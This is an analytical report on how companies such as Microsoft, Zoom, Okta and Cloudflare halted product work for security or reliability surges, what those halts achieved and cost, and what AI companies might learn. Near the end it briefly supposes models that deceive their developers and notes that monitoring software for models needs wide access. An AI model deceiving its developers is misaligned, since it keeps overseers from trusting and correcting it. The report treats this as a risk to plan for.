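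The Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024) calls the break-in preventable. The intruders used a key that Microsoft made in 2016 and meant to retire in March 2021. Staff replaced such keys by hand until 2021, when they stopped altogether after a large outage, and the company never prioritized an automatic system. An old key causes no outage, so nothing in the ordinary running of the service pushed anyone to start replacing keys again. An error budget would miss the problem for the same reason.

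The US State Department discovered the intrusion when it noticed odd activity in its mail, which it reported to Microsoft on 16 June. For ten days Microsoft assumed that the intruders had used ordinary stolen credentials. On 26 June it found forged logins and began an all-hands investigation that ran through the night. It drew up 46 theories of how the intruders had got the key used to forge them, and assigned teams to each. In March 2024 it still did not know the answer, because it had not kept the necessary logs, and extra investigators could not have made up for that.

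The Board concluded that Microsoft's security culture was inadequate and needed an overhaul. It quoted Gates's memo at length (wrongly calling him chief executive at the time) and found that the company had "drifted away from this ethos". It also recommended that Microsoft's leaders consider a step similar to the one in 2002, giving new features a lower priority across the cloud business and all products until they had made substantial security improvements.

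### The Secure Future Initiative

Microsoft announced a new programme, the Secure Future Initiative, in November 2023 and enlarged it the following May. In April 2025, the company put the effort so far at the equivalent of 34,000 engineers working full time for 11 months (*Securing our future*, 2025). That is 374,000 months of work, about 22 times what Gates's figures imply for the 2002 halt.

But "equivalent" means the figure is a sum of working time. It could represent 34,000 engineers who did nothing else or 100,000 who gave a third of their week, and it depends on what Microsoft counts as security work. *Microsoft Delivers an SFI Progress Report*, on the technology site Thurrott, rejects the company's claim to the largest security engineering effort in history, because Microsoft did not stop developing its main products as it did in 2002. Instead, Microsoft made security part of every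 employee's annual review and linked senior executives' pay to it, and those executives review progress every week.

Microsoft's *July 2026 SFI progress report* (2026), published 32 months after the company announced the programme, says that three objectives have reached their target, three are close and twelve have made significant progress. Microsoft's *Securing our future* (2026) adds that 99.97 per cent of user-device pairs now log in by a phishing-resistant method, and that the company has removed 1.4 million unused apps. The bulletin counts of 2004 were better evidence than these measures of defences in place, because they showed how often outsiders still found a way through.

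### Do the gains of a push decay?

Five years after the memo, Howard warned in *Lessons Learned from Five Years of Building More Secure Software* that without continued training "skills might fade and urgency might dissipate". He also found that the age of code predicted vulnerabilities better than its length or complexity. Old code was written before anyone knew of the latest attacks, so a file that passed review in 2002 would slowly become risky again even if nobody changed it. In October 2003, for example, Microsoft patched the web version of Outlook, its email program. Researchers then described a new kind of attack, and within a year Microsoft had to patch the same program again.

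Annual training and repeated reviews deal with both problems, and the Office results suggest that they did so for at least six or seven years. The 2023 failure was in operations, where Microsoft did not replace a key on time. Microsoft designed the SDL for software that customers installed on their own machines. Mark Russinovich, technology chief of its cloud business, notes in the 2022 recollections that the company now also has to run its services securely. Its cloud teams had extended the SDL to cover this, but a programmer could follow every coding rule while the key stayed in use. An AI company could make a similar mistake if it designed a safety review for chatbots and kept using it, unchanged, for models that work unattended for days.

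The Board mainly criticized Microsoft's priorities, which a written process does not protect. The SDL existed throughout the years when, according to the Board, Microsoft neglected security. Competitors did better over the same period, and there is no record of them halting development as Microsoft did in 2002. After a 2009 attack that hit more than two dozen companies, Google rebuilt its login system and automated key replacement where it could.

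It is hard to say when the drift began, because the Board did not measure Microsoft's culture year by year. It looked closely at one break-in and briefly at a second, by a Russian group. The gains of 2002 may have faded within a few years of the last push, or lasted until the company's business moved to the cloud.

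## How did Zoom, Okta and Cloudflare start and end their halts of product work?

Microsoft's 2002 halt ran well past its planned end. More recently, Zoom, which runs video meetings, and Okta, whose software controls how other companies' staff log in, each set aside a fixed 90 days for a halt in product work. Cloudflare halted other work twice, for efforts called Code Red, after a break-in, and Code Orange, after two outages. Both times it returned to normal when it judged that the urgent work was done.

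| | Zoom, 2020 | Okta, 2023–24 | Cloudflare Code Red, 2023–24 | Cloudflare Code Orange, 2025–26 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Security and privacy faults, and false claims about encryption | Break-in to the customer support system | Intruder in internal documents and code | Two worldwide outages |
| Delay before staff moved | Days after public complaints | Roughly four to six weeks after a customer's warning | One day for the investigation, four for the wider effort | At most a month after the first outage |
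| Who moved | "All" engineering and product staff, no number given | Over 400 of 1,000 engineers full time | "A large part" of technical staff, no number given | Nearly every product and engineering team, no number given |
| Exceptions | Security, safety and privacy features | One nearly finished product | Keeping the network running | None named |
| Planned length | 90 days | 90 days | None published | Until the end of March 2026 |
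| Actual length | 90 days | About 90 days, with much security work continuing | 39 days | Into April 2026 at least |
| Output | Over 100 features, outside reviews, stronger encryption | Compulsory extra login checks for administrators, tighter internal rules | Over 5,000 credentials replaced, every network machine rebuilt | Gradual release of settings, emergency access, enforced coding rules |
| What ended it | The date | The date | Cloudflare's judgement that the immediate work was done | Cloudflare's judgement that the listed work was done |

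### Zoom's freeze

Zoom grew from 10 million users in December 2019 to 300 million in April 2020, according to the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), as the pandemic moved offices, schools and families online. Faults that few people had noticed now affected a large part of the public. Windows Central's *Zoom apologizes over security and privacy issues* lists bugs in how Zoom installed itself on Macs, data it shared with Facebook, and a directory that exposed thousands of people's personal details. Zoom also had to admit that it did not encrypt meetings as advertised.

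On 1 April Zoom's chief executive, Eric Yuan, apologised and announced an immediate feature freeze. According to the statement BetaNews reprinted, Zoom was "shifting all our engineering resources" to its biggest trust, safety and privacy problems. The freeze came days after the complaints, but the FTC later alleged that Zoom's misleading claims about encryption went back to at least 2016. Zoom's engineers presumably knew how their own encryption worked. Counting from when someone inside the company could have raised the alarm, Zoom took about four years to respond.

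The freeze was one of seven commitments. Yuan reported on all seven when the 90 days ended (Zoom, 2020).

| Commitment | Position on 1 July 2020 |
|---|---|
| Freeze all features unrelated to privacy, safety or security | Kept for 90 days |
| Have outside experts and typical users review the product | Done, with security firms and campaign groups |
| Publish a report on government requests for users' data | Missed, and put off until "later this year" |
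| Improve the bug bounty, which pays outsiders who report flaws | New system and new manager in place, hiring and faster replies still to come |
| Set up a council of other companies' security chiefs | 36 members, four meetings |
| Pay outside firms to attack the product with inside knowledge of it | Three firms took part |
| Hold a public question session every week | 13 held |

Zoom kept five of its promises, half-finished another and missed one. A week after the freeze began, it had its council and an outside adviser, Alex Stamos, formerly Facebook's security chief (Zoom, 2020). Most of the promises it kept were to carry out activities, which a company can be sure of finishing in 90 days. Finishing them is weaker evidence that the product became safer than, for example, a fall in the number of flaws outsiders found, which Zoom did not report.

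The "over 100 features" are also hard to weigh because the count is a poor measure of how much new software the engineers wrote. A Zoom spokesperson told The Hill (*Zoom to expand security, privacy safeguards*) that part of the work was switching on existing security features by default. This is quick and can protect many people, as it did when Microsoft changed its default settings.

On 22 April, three weeks into the freeze, Zoom (2020) announced a new version with a stronger encryption standard. It did not yet provide end-to-end encryption, in which only the people in a meeting hold the keys and the company cannot listen, though Zoom had wrongly advertised that it already did. Yuan (2020), in *End-to-End Encryption Update*, planned to start testing the feature in July, so customers could not try it until after the freeze had ended.

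The report on government requests was delayed for a different reason. The National noted that Zoom had set the 30 June deadline itself, but it published the report on 18 December, more than five months late. Zoom's *Transparency Report* (2020) explains that until that spring, staff had dealt with each request individually and had kept no records that anyone could sort or count. Most of the new procedures for recording requests started around 1 July, and Zoom could not guarantee its figures for May and June. The company needed lawyers, a filing system and some months of data, so moving more programmers to the task would hardly have brought the date forward.

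Zoom's commitment was public and had a deadline, so outsiders noticed at once when the company missed it. TechRadar reported it under the headline *Zoom confirms it missed this major security milestone*. Companies that announce only that security is now their priority don't risk publicly missing a deadline.

### What the authorities found at Zoom

New York's attorney general reached an agreement with Zoom in May, about five weeks into the freeze. The agreement required better encryption and annual penetration tests, according to EPIC's *New York AG Reaches Agreement with Zoom over Privacy Violations* (2020). Zoom said the agreement recognised its work under the 90-day plan.

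The FTC announced its own settlement in November. It alleged that Zoom had kept keys that would have let it read customers' meetings, and had stored some recordings unencrypted for up to 60 days despite telling customers that it encrypted them immediately. It also objected to a program that Zoom had secretly installed on Macs in July 2018. The program bypassed a warning in Apple's browser, remained when users deleted Zoom, and could reinstall Zoom without asking. Apple removed the program a year later.

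All this conduct predates the freeze, so the settlement cannot show whether the 90 days worked, but its terms show what the FTC thought Zoom still needed. Zoom had to assess its security risks every year, run a programme for managing vulnerabilities and check each software update for flaws. It also had to obtain independent assessments for 20 years, according to Ad Law Access' *Zoom Agrees to Settle FTC’s Data Security Charges* (2020), and the FTC wanted one every two years. Zoom paid nothing, and two of the five commissioners dissented.

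Prosecutors charged a Zoom employee in China with conspiring to disrupt meetings held during the freeze, in May and June 2020, to commemorate the Tiananmen Square massacre, according to the US Justice Department's *China-Based Executive at U.S. Telecommunications Company Charged with Disrupting Video Meetings*. Zoom dismissed him and said he had tried to get round its internal access controls. It also acknowledged ending some of the meetings after requests from the Chinese authorities. Fortune (2020) reported that the securities regulator and two US Attorney's offices had been investigating Zoom for months, partly over its dealings with foreign governments. Nearly every engineer at Zoom was supposed to be working on safety and privacy at the time, but the freeze mainly targeted software, and this dispute was over what an employee could do and which governments the company would obey.

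### Why Okta needed two plans

Okta had 18,800 customers by late 2023, and a break-in at Okta can give an attacker a way into those companies. In early 2022 a hacking group called Lapsus$ broke into Sitel, an outside firm that handled customer support for Okta. Okta disclosed this only after the hackers posted about it.

Okta responded in April 2022 with a Security Action Plan that covered outside firms with access to its customer support systems, its own incident response, and its communication with customers. That October, Okta (2022) said that every action was complete.

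Less than a year later, an intruder again had access to a customer support system, this time Okta's own, from 28 September to 17 October 2023. According to CRN's *Okta’s 90-Day Delay On Product Releases Is A ‘Critical’ Step*, Okta took more than two weeks to acknowledge concerns raised by a customer, BeyondTrust. Okta first said that the intruder had reached files belonging to 134 customers, less than 1 per cent of the total. On 29 November it said the intruder had also taken the names and email addresses of everyone who used the support system. Okta's incident response and customer communication both failed its customers, although it had finished improving them a year before.

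McKinnon, the chief executive, explained the gap to investors on an earnings call the same day (transcript in Okta, 2023). He said Okta's earlier security work had gone mostly into the product and the machines that run it, and had been less thorough for the rest of the company, such as its suppliers and the applications and hardware its staff used. David Bradbury, the security chief, told Cybersecurity Dive in February 2024 that the first plan had got neither the speed nor the priority right, and that security had never been one of Okta's stated values.

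So the second plan, called Program Bedrock, took in the whole company. It had four parts:

- staff at every level proposed security improvements and got time to build them;
- outside experts advised on how Okta should arrange its internal systems;
- executives told everyone that security came before growth;
- product teams added features that protect customers from the kinds of attack Okta had seen.

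### What the 90 days were for

Sources disagree about when the Okta sprint began. Bradbury dated it to early November, but Cybersecurity Dive reported that month that it had started in mid-November. Okta therefore started the sprint about two to four weeks after it first disclosed the breach publicly, on 20 October. BeyondTrust had warned the company before then.

McKinnon told investors that new products would come out about 90 days late, except for Okta Privileged Access, which went on sale that week. The exception seems easy to defend, because the product improves security by controlling who can use a company's most powerful accounts, and delaying it would have freed few engineers since they had already built it. But managers could also argue that stopping any project close to launch would free few engineers, and a halt with many such exceptions would stop little work.

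Bradbury said in late February that over 400 of Okta's 1,000 engineers were working on security full time, in addition to a security team of more than 200. The 90 days had probably just ended, so these figures may understate the peak. Even with security as the only priority, the halt may have moved only about 40 per cent of engineers to full-time security work, while the others kept the service running or helped part time.

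McKinnon gave investors two reasons for a sprint. Okta could still make enough improvements to reduce the risk significantly, and a sprint would make the priority clear to everyone. He thought the second reason was probably more important. He said that executing a plan requires a clear priority, and that nothing makes a priority clearer than 90 days of full focus.

In one of his examples, Okta had let customers' administrators log in without a second proof of identity, such as a code from a phone. Staff knew this was risky, but requiring the extra step made the product slower to set up, and over the years the company had sometimes chosen convenience. During a sprint, staff no longer have to weigh that requirement against a sales target. In Axios' *Okta introduces new security plan after October cyberattack*, McKinnon said companies usually know what to do about security but struggle with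 "competing priorities". An error budget settles the same kind of conflict over reliability in advance.

If he was right, a sprint mostly lets people do work they had already thought of. That would explain how a company could achieve something in 90 days. It would also mean the company could expect less from another sprint soon afterwards, since the backlog would be shorter.

By the end of February, Okta required the extra login step for all administrators. It also automatically ended sessions that moved to a different network, which makes a stolen login less useful. It stopped staff from using personal phones for work and held leaders accountable for security in their performance reviews. But some of the customer features were optional, and Bradbury admitted that the balance was still wrong.

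Two analysts on the November call had asked how anyone would know that Okta had done enough. One asked how long it would take to reach "relative comfort", and McKinnon answered that the company would do its sprint and then keep going. The other asked for concrete checkpoints. McKinnon promised to publish changes that customers could see, but said Okta had to think more about how to report the internal work. The sprint therefore had an end date but no public exit criteria. Bradbury's own test was no breaches for the next few years, which nobody could have applied in February 2024.

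Okta kept working on security after the sprint, as it had said it would. That October, Okta (2024) reported that it had completed three of its seven goals for making its products secure by design, that three more were on track, and that one was in progress. It had found the goals easy to meet in the vast majority of its products but much harder in all of them.

### Four credentials

The break-in at Okta also led to the surge at Cloudflare. The intruder had taken Cloudflare credentials, the passwords and digital keys that let people and programs into a system. Cloudflare found out in October 2023 and replaced thousands of them. It did not replace four, which belonged to an access token and three accounts that programs use, because staff believed they were no longer in use.

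*Thanksgiving 2023 security incident*, Cloudflare's account by Prince, Graham-Cumming and Bourzikas, gives the times of what followed to the minute. An intruder began trying the four credentials on 14 November and got into the company's internal documents the next day. Cloudflare believes the intruder worked for a government. The intruder searched for information on remote access and passwords, and read some records of Cloudflare's response to the Okta breach.

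On 23 November, Thanksgiving in the United States, the intruder added one of the stolen accounts to an administrator group. An automatic alert reached the security team two minutes later.

| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 23 November, 16:00 | Alert |
| 16:12 | Security staff start to investigate |
| 16:35 | They disable the stolen account |
| 17:23 | They disable an account that the intruder had created |
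| 17:43 | Cloudflare declares an incident |
| 24 November, 10:44 | Last sign of the intruder |
| 11:59 | Staff remove the intruder's software |

Cloudflare took an hour and 43 minutes to declare the incident, about as long as PagerDuty took to declare the one involving its time servers. The delay probably mattered less at Cloudflare, since its security staff had already shut off two accounts. On 24 November they called in everyone they needed from across the company to check what the intruder had reached.

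On Monday 27 November, after the emergency response had largely succeeded, Cloudflare moved a large part of its technical staff, inside and outside the security team, to an effort called Code Red. The intruder had studied how the network worked and copied 76 source code repositories to a server, and Cloudflare assumed that the copies had left the company. It wanted to make this information useless for a second attempt and to remove any access the intruder still had that did not show in its logs.

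Cloudflare's engineers replaced every production credential, more than 5,000 in all. They examined 4,893 systems for signs of the intruder, wiped and restarted every machine in the global network, and searched code and old support files for forgotten passwords. The intruder had also tried and failed to get into an unopened data centre in Brazil. Cloudflare sent the equipment from that site back to its manufacturers and replaced it, even though they found nothing wrong.

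Replacing every credential in Code Red took Cloudflare a lot of work, but it dealt with the cause of the break-in because staff no longer had to judge which ones were in use. In October, they had misjudged four out of thousands.

Cloudflare ended the "immediate" effort on 5 January 2024 and left work on credentials, software and alerts to continue at an ordinary pace. It has not published any end date or exit criteria set in advance. But much of the work, such as replacing 5,000 credentials, could be counted, so a team could easily tell when it was done. CrowdStrike, an outside security firm, checked the investigation and found no intruder activity that Cloudflare had missed. That supports Cloudflare's account of the intrusion but doesn't measure how much safer the company became.

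### Code Orange

On 18 November 2025 Cloudflare's network failed for about two hours and ten minutes, and many websites showed error pages. On 5 December it failed again for 25 minutes, affecting 28 per cent of the applications behind it. Both times, Cloudflare had sent a faulty settings change to the whole network at once. Cloudflare rushed out the December change to protect customers from a flaw in React that had become public two days before.

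Cloudflare normally releases new software in stages, starting with its own employees' traffic, and automatically reverses a release if something goes wrong. Settings changes skipped these stages and reached 90 per cent of servers within seconds. This speed helps against fast-moving attackers, but it also spreads a mistake everywhere before anyone can notice.

Cloudflare's *Code Orange* (2025) announced the response on 19 December. Work on the project was "prioritized above all else", and teams could pause any other work to help each other with it. Cloudflare had declared a Code Orange only once before, and a rule like this is effective partly because the company rarely uses it.

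Under the plan, engineers would release settings in stages, make each system fail harmlessly when another sent it bad data, and ensure that staff could reach their repair tools in an outage. Cloudflare's own login protections had locked some staff out during the outages. Cloudflare aimed to finish by the end of the first quarter of 2026, "and largely before then".

In spring 2026 Cloudflare announced that it had finished the programme earlier that month, after "two and a bit quarters". The work ran at least a week past its target, since it included a drill with more than 200 staff on 7 April. Cloudflare had another outage in February, while the work was under way.

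Cloudflare's engineers had built a tool called Snapstone, which releases changes to settings gradually and reverses them if they cause trouble. If the file that caused the November outage appeared again, the system would keep using the previous version or let traffic through without the file. Engineers also created backup ways to log in to 18 essential services.

Cloudflare tried to keep its improvements from being lost over time, which Microsoft had found difficult. It collected its engineering rules in an internal Codex that every product team must follow. AI tools check each proposed change against the Codex, and people do an extra review of any possible violation. Cloudflare says two of these rules would have stopped the code behind both outages. It is too early to tell whether people will still keep the Codex up to date in five years.

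### When the date and the list disagree

Zoom in 2020 and Cloudflare in Code Orange each published an end date and a list of tasks. Zoom kept to its date and lifted its freeze on 1 July, with one commitment missed and another half done. Cloudflare still had work to do on its end date, at the end of March, and continued past it.

A fixed end date makes a halt easier to start. An executive can tell customers when the late products will arrive, as McKinnon did, engineers know when they will get their projects back, and the company can roughly estimate the cost. But the halt then ends whether or not the danger has passed, and managers have a reason to prefer tasks that can be finished by then. Zoom's council and question sessions fitted into 90 days, but end-to-end encryption and the records for the transparency report did not. Unfinished work goes back to competing with new features, which by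 McKinnon's account is how Okta's backlog arose. Zoom and Okta both chose 90 days, although their problems were quite different. That is about one financial quarter, which may have influenced the choice more than any estimate of the work.

Ending a halt when the work is complete avoids this, but the halt can overrun, as Microsoft's did. A less visible and possibly larger risk is that the list of work is too short. Okta finished everything in its 2022 plan and still suffered another serious breach within a year, because the plan dealt mainly with how the previous attackers had got in. Cloudflare's staff likewise thought in October 2023 that they had replaced every credential that mattered, but they had missed some. Finishing an incomplete list probably made staff at both companies less watchful.

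The company that writes the list of work usually also decides whether it has finished. In December 2025 Cloudflare promised to cover "all production systems" with staged releases of settings. When it announced completion, it said that changes no longer reach the network instantly "in most cases", and it described full coverage only for products that handle customers' traffic. There may be good reasons for leaving some systems out, but a list can shrink this way towards the end of a surge without anybody announcing it. Cloudflare also defined success as completing the work that would have prevented the two outages, which is less informative about what might cause the next one.

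An AI company's choice of when to end a halt would depend on the emergency. After a theft of credentials, it could work as Cloudflare did in Code Red, because it can count its credentials and machines and replace them all. Nobody can list every way a model might deceive its developers, so a promise to keep researchers on that problem until they finish could hold them there indefinitely or tempt managers to shorten the list. A fixed end date would return them to capabilities work whatever they had found. Anthropic set exit criteria for a surge of its own in 2026. A company could also set a date for deciding whether the teams had met the criteria, rather than a date for their return. Zoom, Okta and Cloudflare all made the decision themselves, but an AI company could leave it to people with nothing to gain from new products, much as Microsoft's central security team judged finished products.

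## What do these surges cost, and what goes wrong in them?

Companies that publish accounts of their surges describe the work in detail but say little about the people who did it. The evidence on staff fatigue comes mostly from surveys and academic studies, and it is more limited than the frequent talk of burnout suggests.

### Lost holidays and tired staff

ISC2, an association that certifies security professionals, polled 269 of them online in February 2022 about their work on Log4Shell. According to ISC2's *The severity of the Log4j crisis highlights the real-world consequences* (2022), 48 per cent said their teams had given up holidays and weekends, and 52 per cent said the work had taken weeks or more than a month. The poll also found that 23 per cent said they had fallen behind on their security plans for 2022, and 27 per cent thought their organisation had been less secure while it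 dealt with the flaw.

ISC2 warns that the sample does not represent the profession. People who lost their Christmas holiday were presumably more likely to answer. ISC2 also uses the results to argue that companies should hire and train more security staff. Some comments in ISC2's *LOG4J REMEDIATION EXPOSES* (2022) are more informative than the percentages. One respondent said the repeated patches were the hardest part, because "every week a new iteration would come out" and the team had to reassess everything. Another said their team was using the episode to fix many faulty processes.

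The work also lasted longer than the emergency. In April 2022 the security company Valtix reported that 77 per cent of the 200 people it surveyed were still patching Log4Shell (Combs 2022, *Survey*). Valtix sells protection for cloud systems, so it had a reason to stress the problem.

The Cyber Safety Review Board wrote that the forced pace had caused burnout that could drive people out of the profession. It cited a blog post by Britain's National Cyber Security Centre dated 17 December 2021, a week after the first patch. That was too early to see lasting burnout, so the Board's remark is better read as a sensible worry than as a finding.

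*Burnout in Cybersecurity Incident Responders*, a peer-reviewed study by Nepal, Hernandez and colleagues, combined questionnaires with records of digital activity from 35 people who respond to security incidents. The 19 who were burned out often worked more than 40 hours a week, slept badly, and spent more time on email, meetings and after-hours work. Burnout was also associated with little control over the work and little recognition for it, both of which a manager can improve even when the hours cannot change. The study is small and cannot show which of these causes the others.

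Fatigue can harm the response as well as the responders. *A Survey-Based Quantitative Analysis of Stress Factors and Their Impacts* (2024) cites earlier research that linked persistent burnout to poorer decisions at the centres where analysts watch for attacks and have to judge, for example, whether an odd login is an intruder.

In *Cyber Exodus*, Mehjabin, Kim and colleagues (2026) provide the best evidence against blaming emergencies for burnout. They studied what security staff write under pseudonyms, because 60 per cent of those in a survey they cite said they were unlikely to tell managers about stress or burnout. They collected 354,861 posts from five Reddit forums, covering January 2018 to April 2026, and used a language model to identify 12,237 that showed signs of burnout. They then compared the weekly number of these posts with the weekly number of new vulnerabilities that scored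 above 9.5 out of 10 for severity.

Mehjabin and colleagues found no reliable increase in posts about burnout in the weeks after a cluster of severe flaws. If emergencies cause burnout, they should produce such an increase. One of the many combinations tested passed the statistical threshold, but the researchers attributed this to chance. Their test compares one week with the next, so it would miss exhaustion that builds over months. It also counts every severe flaw equally, though few lead to a response like the one to Log4Shell.

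In the same study, 40.7 per cent of posts whose only symptom was detachment or cynicism mentioned leaving, against 20.8 per cent of posts whose only symptom was exhaustion. Detachment was associated with disillusionment and a clash of values, but not significantly with understaffing. The study recorded intentions to leave and did not track whether anyone resigned. Still, an AI company that reassigns researchers should perhaps worry less about one hard month than about giving them safety work they consider pointless.

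### A patch that opened another hole

A fix written in a hurry can have its own flaws. Amazon publicly released its hot patch for Log4j on 12 December 2021, three days after Log4Shell became public, and two days later extended it to containers, which isolate programs that share a machine.

The hot patch constantly searched each machine for running programs named "java". When it found one in a container, it ran the container's copy of the program twice, once to learn its version and once to insert the fix. According to Unit 42's *AWS's Log4Shell Hot Patch Vulnerable to Container Escape and Privilege Escalation*, the hot patch ran those copies outside the container's restrictions and with full control of the machine. An attacker who controlled one container, even one with no real Java program in it, could therefore name a harmful program "java", wait for the hot patch to run it, and take control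 of the whole machine.

Unit 42, Palo Alto Networks' security research team, noticed the problem on 20 December. Amazon issued fixes on 23 December, and on 27 December Unit 42 reported ways to bypass them. Amazon released the final fixes on 19 April 2022, 18 weeks after the container version of the hot patch. From 17 December, Amazon's version of Linux had installed the hot patch automatically along with its Java packages, so some customers probably had it without knowing. AWS listed four vulnerabilities in *Reported Apache Log4j Hotpatch Issues* (2022) and told customers to update immediately.

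Amazon was probably still right to release the hot patch when it did. Log4Shell let attackers anywhere on the internet take over a server, while the new flaws helped only attackers who were already running a program on the machine. Unit 42, a rival security team, advised anyone still exposed to Log4Shell to fix that first. It also credited the hot patch with helping to stop "countless attacks", though nobody can check that claim.

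Unit 42 also thought that many customers might keep the hot patch running after upgrading Log4j made it unnecessary, since they had little reason to remove it. Giving every mitigation an owner and a removal date would help. An AI company that rushed out new software to monitor its models could make the same kind of mistake as Amazon, because a monitor usually needs wide access to the systems where the models run.

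### An outage caused by reliability work

Cloudflare's outage of 20 February 2026 came from Code Orange, its programme for preventing outages. Some customers bring their own blocks of internet addresses to Cloudflare, which tells the rest of the internet to send it traffic for those addresses. When a customer wanted to withdraw a block, Cloudflare's staff removed it by hand. Code Orange aimed to replace risky manual jobs like this one with automatic ones (Tuber and Trumic, 2026, *Cloudflare outage on February 20, 2026*).

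Engineers wrote a program to regularly fetch a list of address blocks awaiting deletion from Cloudflare's address system and delete them. The request included the right filter, "pending delete", but left its value blank. The address system ignored the blank filter and returned every customer's block, and the program began deleting the blocks on that list.

The deletions started at 17:56 UTC. Cloudflare declared an incident 22 minutes later, and an engineer stopped the program at 18:46, after it had withdrawn about 1,100 of 4,306 blocks. Many customers could switch their blocks back on themselves, but Cloudflare's servers had also lost the settings for about 300 blocks, and engineers did not finish restoring those settings until 23:03. Cloudflare says the incident lasted six hours and seven minutes, but its timeline covers an hour less.

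Haste explains less of this than one might expect. Engineers had reviewed and tested the code, and it was finished 15 days before Cloudflare released it. But they had tested only the steps a customer would take, not a program deleting blocks by itself. Code Orange was also supposed to give the address system staged checks and a quick way to reverse a bad change, but the programme took on this dangerous job before either was ready.

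A security push involves many changes, and changes cause most outages. A company can reduce the risk of outages by first building tools to undo changes. Building these tools first is hard to defend in the early weeks of a surge, when executives want to see problems fixed.

### When the emergencies keep coming

Surges are manageable for companies that rarely need them. Emergencies became much more frequent after April 2026, when Anthropic introduced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that is very good at finding software flaws. *Bugmageddon?* (Hendrix and Faler, 2026) reports that the number of vulnerabilities made public that year passed 100,000 on 13 November, more than double the total for all of 2025. That is about 315 a day. In July, Microsoft fixed 622 flaws in its monthly release.

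Most of these flaws did not justify pulling staff off other work. Daniel Stenberg, who leads development of the free data-transfer tool curl, argued that the flaws AI models found tended to be exotic and hard for attackers to use. He was one of seven specialists who spoke to Reuters in October and disagreed about how much hacking would follow (reprinted in Republic World as *AI-Discovered Bugs May Soon Trigger Fresh Disruptions, Cyber Experts Say*). Matthew Prince, Cloudflare's chief executive, expected a new alarm every week for about two years.

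The interviews followed the discovery of serious flaws in PHP, a programming language used by a large share of the world's websites. Some operators doubted they could patch before attackers arrived, so they took their sites offline. This was an effective mitigation, but users lost access to the sites.

That month the chief executive of Atomicwork, a software start-up, gathered his roughly 30 engineers and told them to drop everything for security, according to The Information's *‘Nobody’s Ready’*. A small company can do this in one meeting, but it has no spare engineers to keep working on the product. Bank of America avoided this problem by bringing in 1,000 contractors to patch flaws that Mythos had found. Other companies may not be able to hire the help they want. By November, specialists in responding to break-ins were so busy that they were turning customers away, according to McMillan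 (2026) in *What’s Behind the String of Tech Outages Disrupting Business and Travel*.

The evidence on response times is slight and mixed. Kara Sprague runs HackerOne, which handles reports of flaws for other companies. Sprague (2026) says in *AI floods security teams with findings* that companies now fix critical flaws about 50 per cent faster, while the backlog of unresolved ones has grown nearly 29-fold. Both can be true if teams fix the worst flaws and leave the rest. Stephen Boyer of the security company Bitsight recommends roughly that in IT Brew's *How cybersecurity pros can handle a tide of AI-discovered vulnerabilities*. He advises teams to start with flaws that attackers are already using in software the company runs, since they "will not and cannot get to everything". A company that follows this advice responds quickly to each alarm but gets steadily worse at ordinary upkeep.

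Volunteers who maintain free software cannot reassign staff to handle a surge of security reports. About 15 per cent of the reports sent to the curl project used to be valid. In 2025 people flooded it with reports written by AI, and the share fell to 5 per cent, according to *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security* (2026). Maintainers then had to read about 20 reports to find one real flaw, up from about seven. The project stopped paying for reports in January 2026. AI reports later improved a good deal, but this did not reduce the work, because curl's maintainers now spend several hours a day reading good ones.

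*AI Slop is DDoSing Open Source* (2026), which draws on interviews with 11 maintainers, describes other projects that accept contributions only by invitation or have stopped taking vulnerability reports from outsiders. Google paused new submissions to its reward programme for open-source flaws on 1 October. *Copilot or Culprit?* (2026), a study of 120,918 bug reports from 101 projects, found that maintainers follow up less on bugs that AI discovered. Maintainers also increasingly use AI to investigate bugs and suggest fixes, which may eventually let them keep up with the reports. Linus Torvalds, who created Linux, saw signs in November that the surge in reports had peaked.

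### Did the rush to patch break things?

Several large American organisations suffered outages in one week of November 2026. This table lists the explanations they gave, as the Associated Press reported them in KSL's *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes*.

| Organisation | What failed | Its own explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Email, Teams and other office services worldwide | Partly a hidden defect in a network fix that it began installing in the summer |
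| Federal Aviation Administration | Its network, which halted flights nationwide for over four hours | A malfunction in the network |
| JPMorgan Chase | Customers' transactions | A software bug |
| Apple | Its app store, music and support services | An internal update |
| National Security Agency (NSA) | An internal network for classified messages | An interruption during scheduled maintenance |

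Mark Warner, vice chair of the Senate Intelligence Committee, blamed the outages on pressure to fix AI-discovered flaws, which leads organisations to apply several updates at once. Singh's *US tech outages linked to rush to fix AI-detected software vulnerabilities* reports that Anne Neuberger, a former White House cybersecurity official, suspected the same cause for the NSA's outage. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, was more definite. He told Fox News that some systems, including the NSA's, had failed to restart after the PHP patches, according to the Associated Press story in Head Topics' *String of tech outages hits Microsoft, FAA, United, JPMorgan, Apple, Marriott*.

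The NSA case is the only one in which an official tied the failure directly to security patching. Microsoft denied that AI was involved in its outage and did not say what its network fix was for. *‘The whole internet screams at once’* (Gioino, 2026) reports that the research chief of Downdetector, a site that counts outage reports, saw "a bit of a coincidence" and a falling trend. Hurried patching does break systems, as Cloudflare's December 2025 outage showed, but the outages that week are weak evidence that it now happens more often.

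### Does a halt cost less than a breach?

Defenders of surges can accept all these costs and still argue that a breach would cost more. A halt is worthwhile if its cost is less than the cost of a breach multiplied by how much the halt lowers the chance of one.

The cost of the surge is the easiest of these to estimate. At an assumed $100 an hour, the federal department that spent 33,000 hours on Log4Shell spent $3.3 million. If a successful attack would have cost the department $33 million, the response was worthwhile if it made such an attack at least ten percentage points less likely. It very probably did, because anyone could exploit the flaw and attackers were already scanning for it.

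By the same calculation, Microsoft's $100 million halt in 2002 was worth its cost if it reduced the chance of a $1 billion loss by ten percentage points. Whether it did is much less certain, because the engineers were looking for flaws that nobody had yet reported, and nobody knows which of them attackers would have found. But the benefit was spread over several years and many possible attacks, which makes the halt easier to justify. There are no comparable figures for the cost of the halts at Zoom, Okta or Cloudflare.

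Figures for avoided harm are worse. ISC2 attributes the absence of major Log4j breaches largely to defenders' hard work, but the Board could not tell how much was due to that work and how much to the danger having been overestimated. Any new risk a surge creates, such as the weaker protection some ISC2 respondents noticed, also reduces its net benefit.

The reply has a more basic problem. Okta and Cloudflare stopped other work after intruders had already got in, so they bore the cost of both the breach and the halt. The real alternative to a long halt was usually to do the same security work gradually, without delaying every product or asking staff to work weekends. Google seems to have done this after the 2009 attack. If a company would do the work gradually, that is probably the better choice. McKinnon's case for Okta's sprint was that Okta had not done so, because it kept putting other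 priorities ahead of security. That argument depends on the company's record, so a large estimate of the cost of a breach doesn't settle it.

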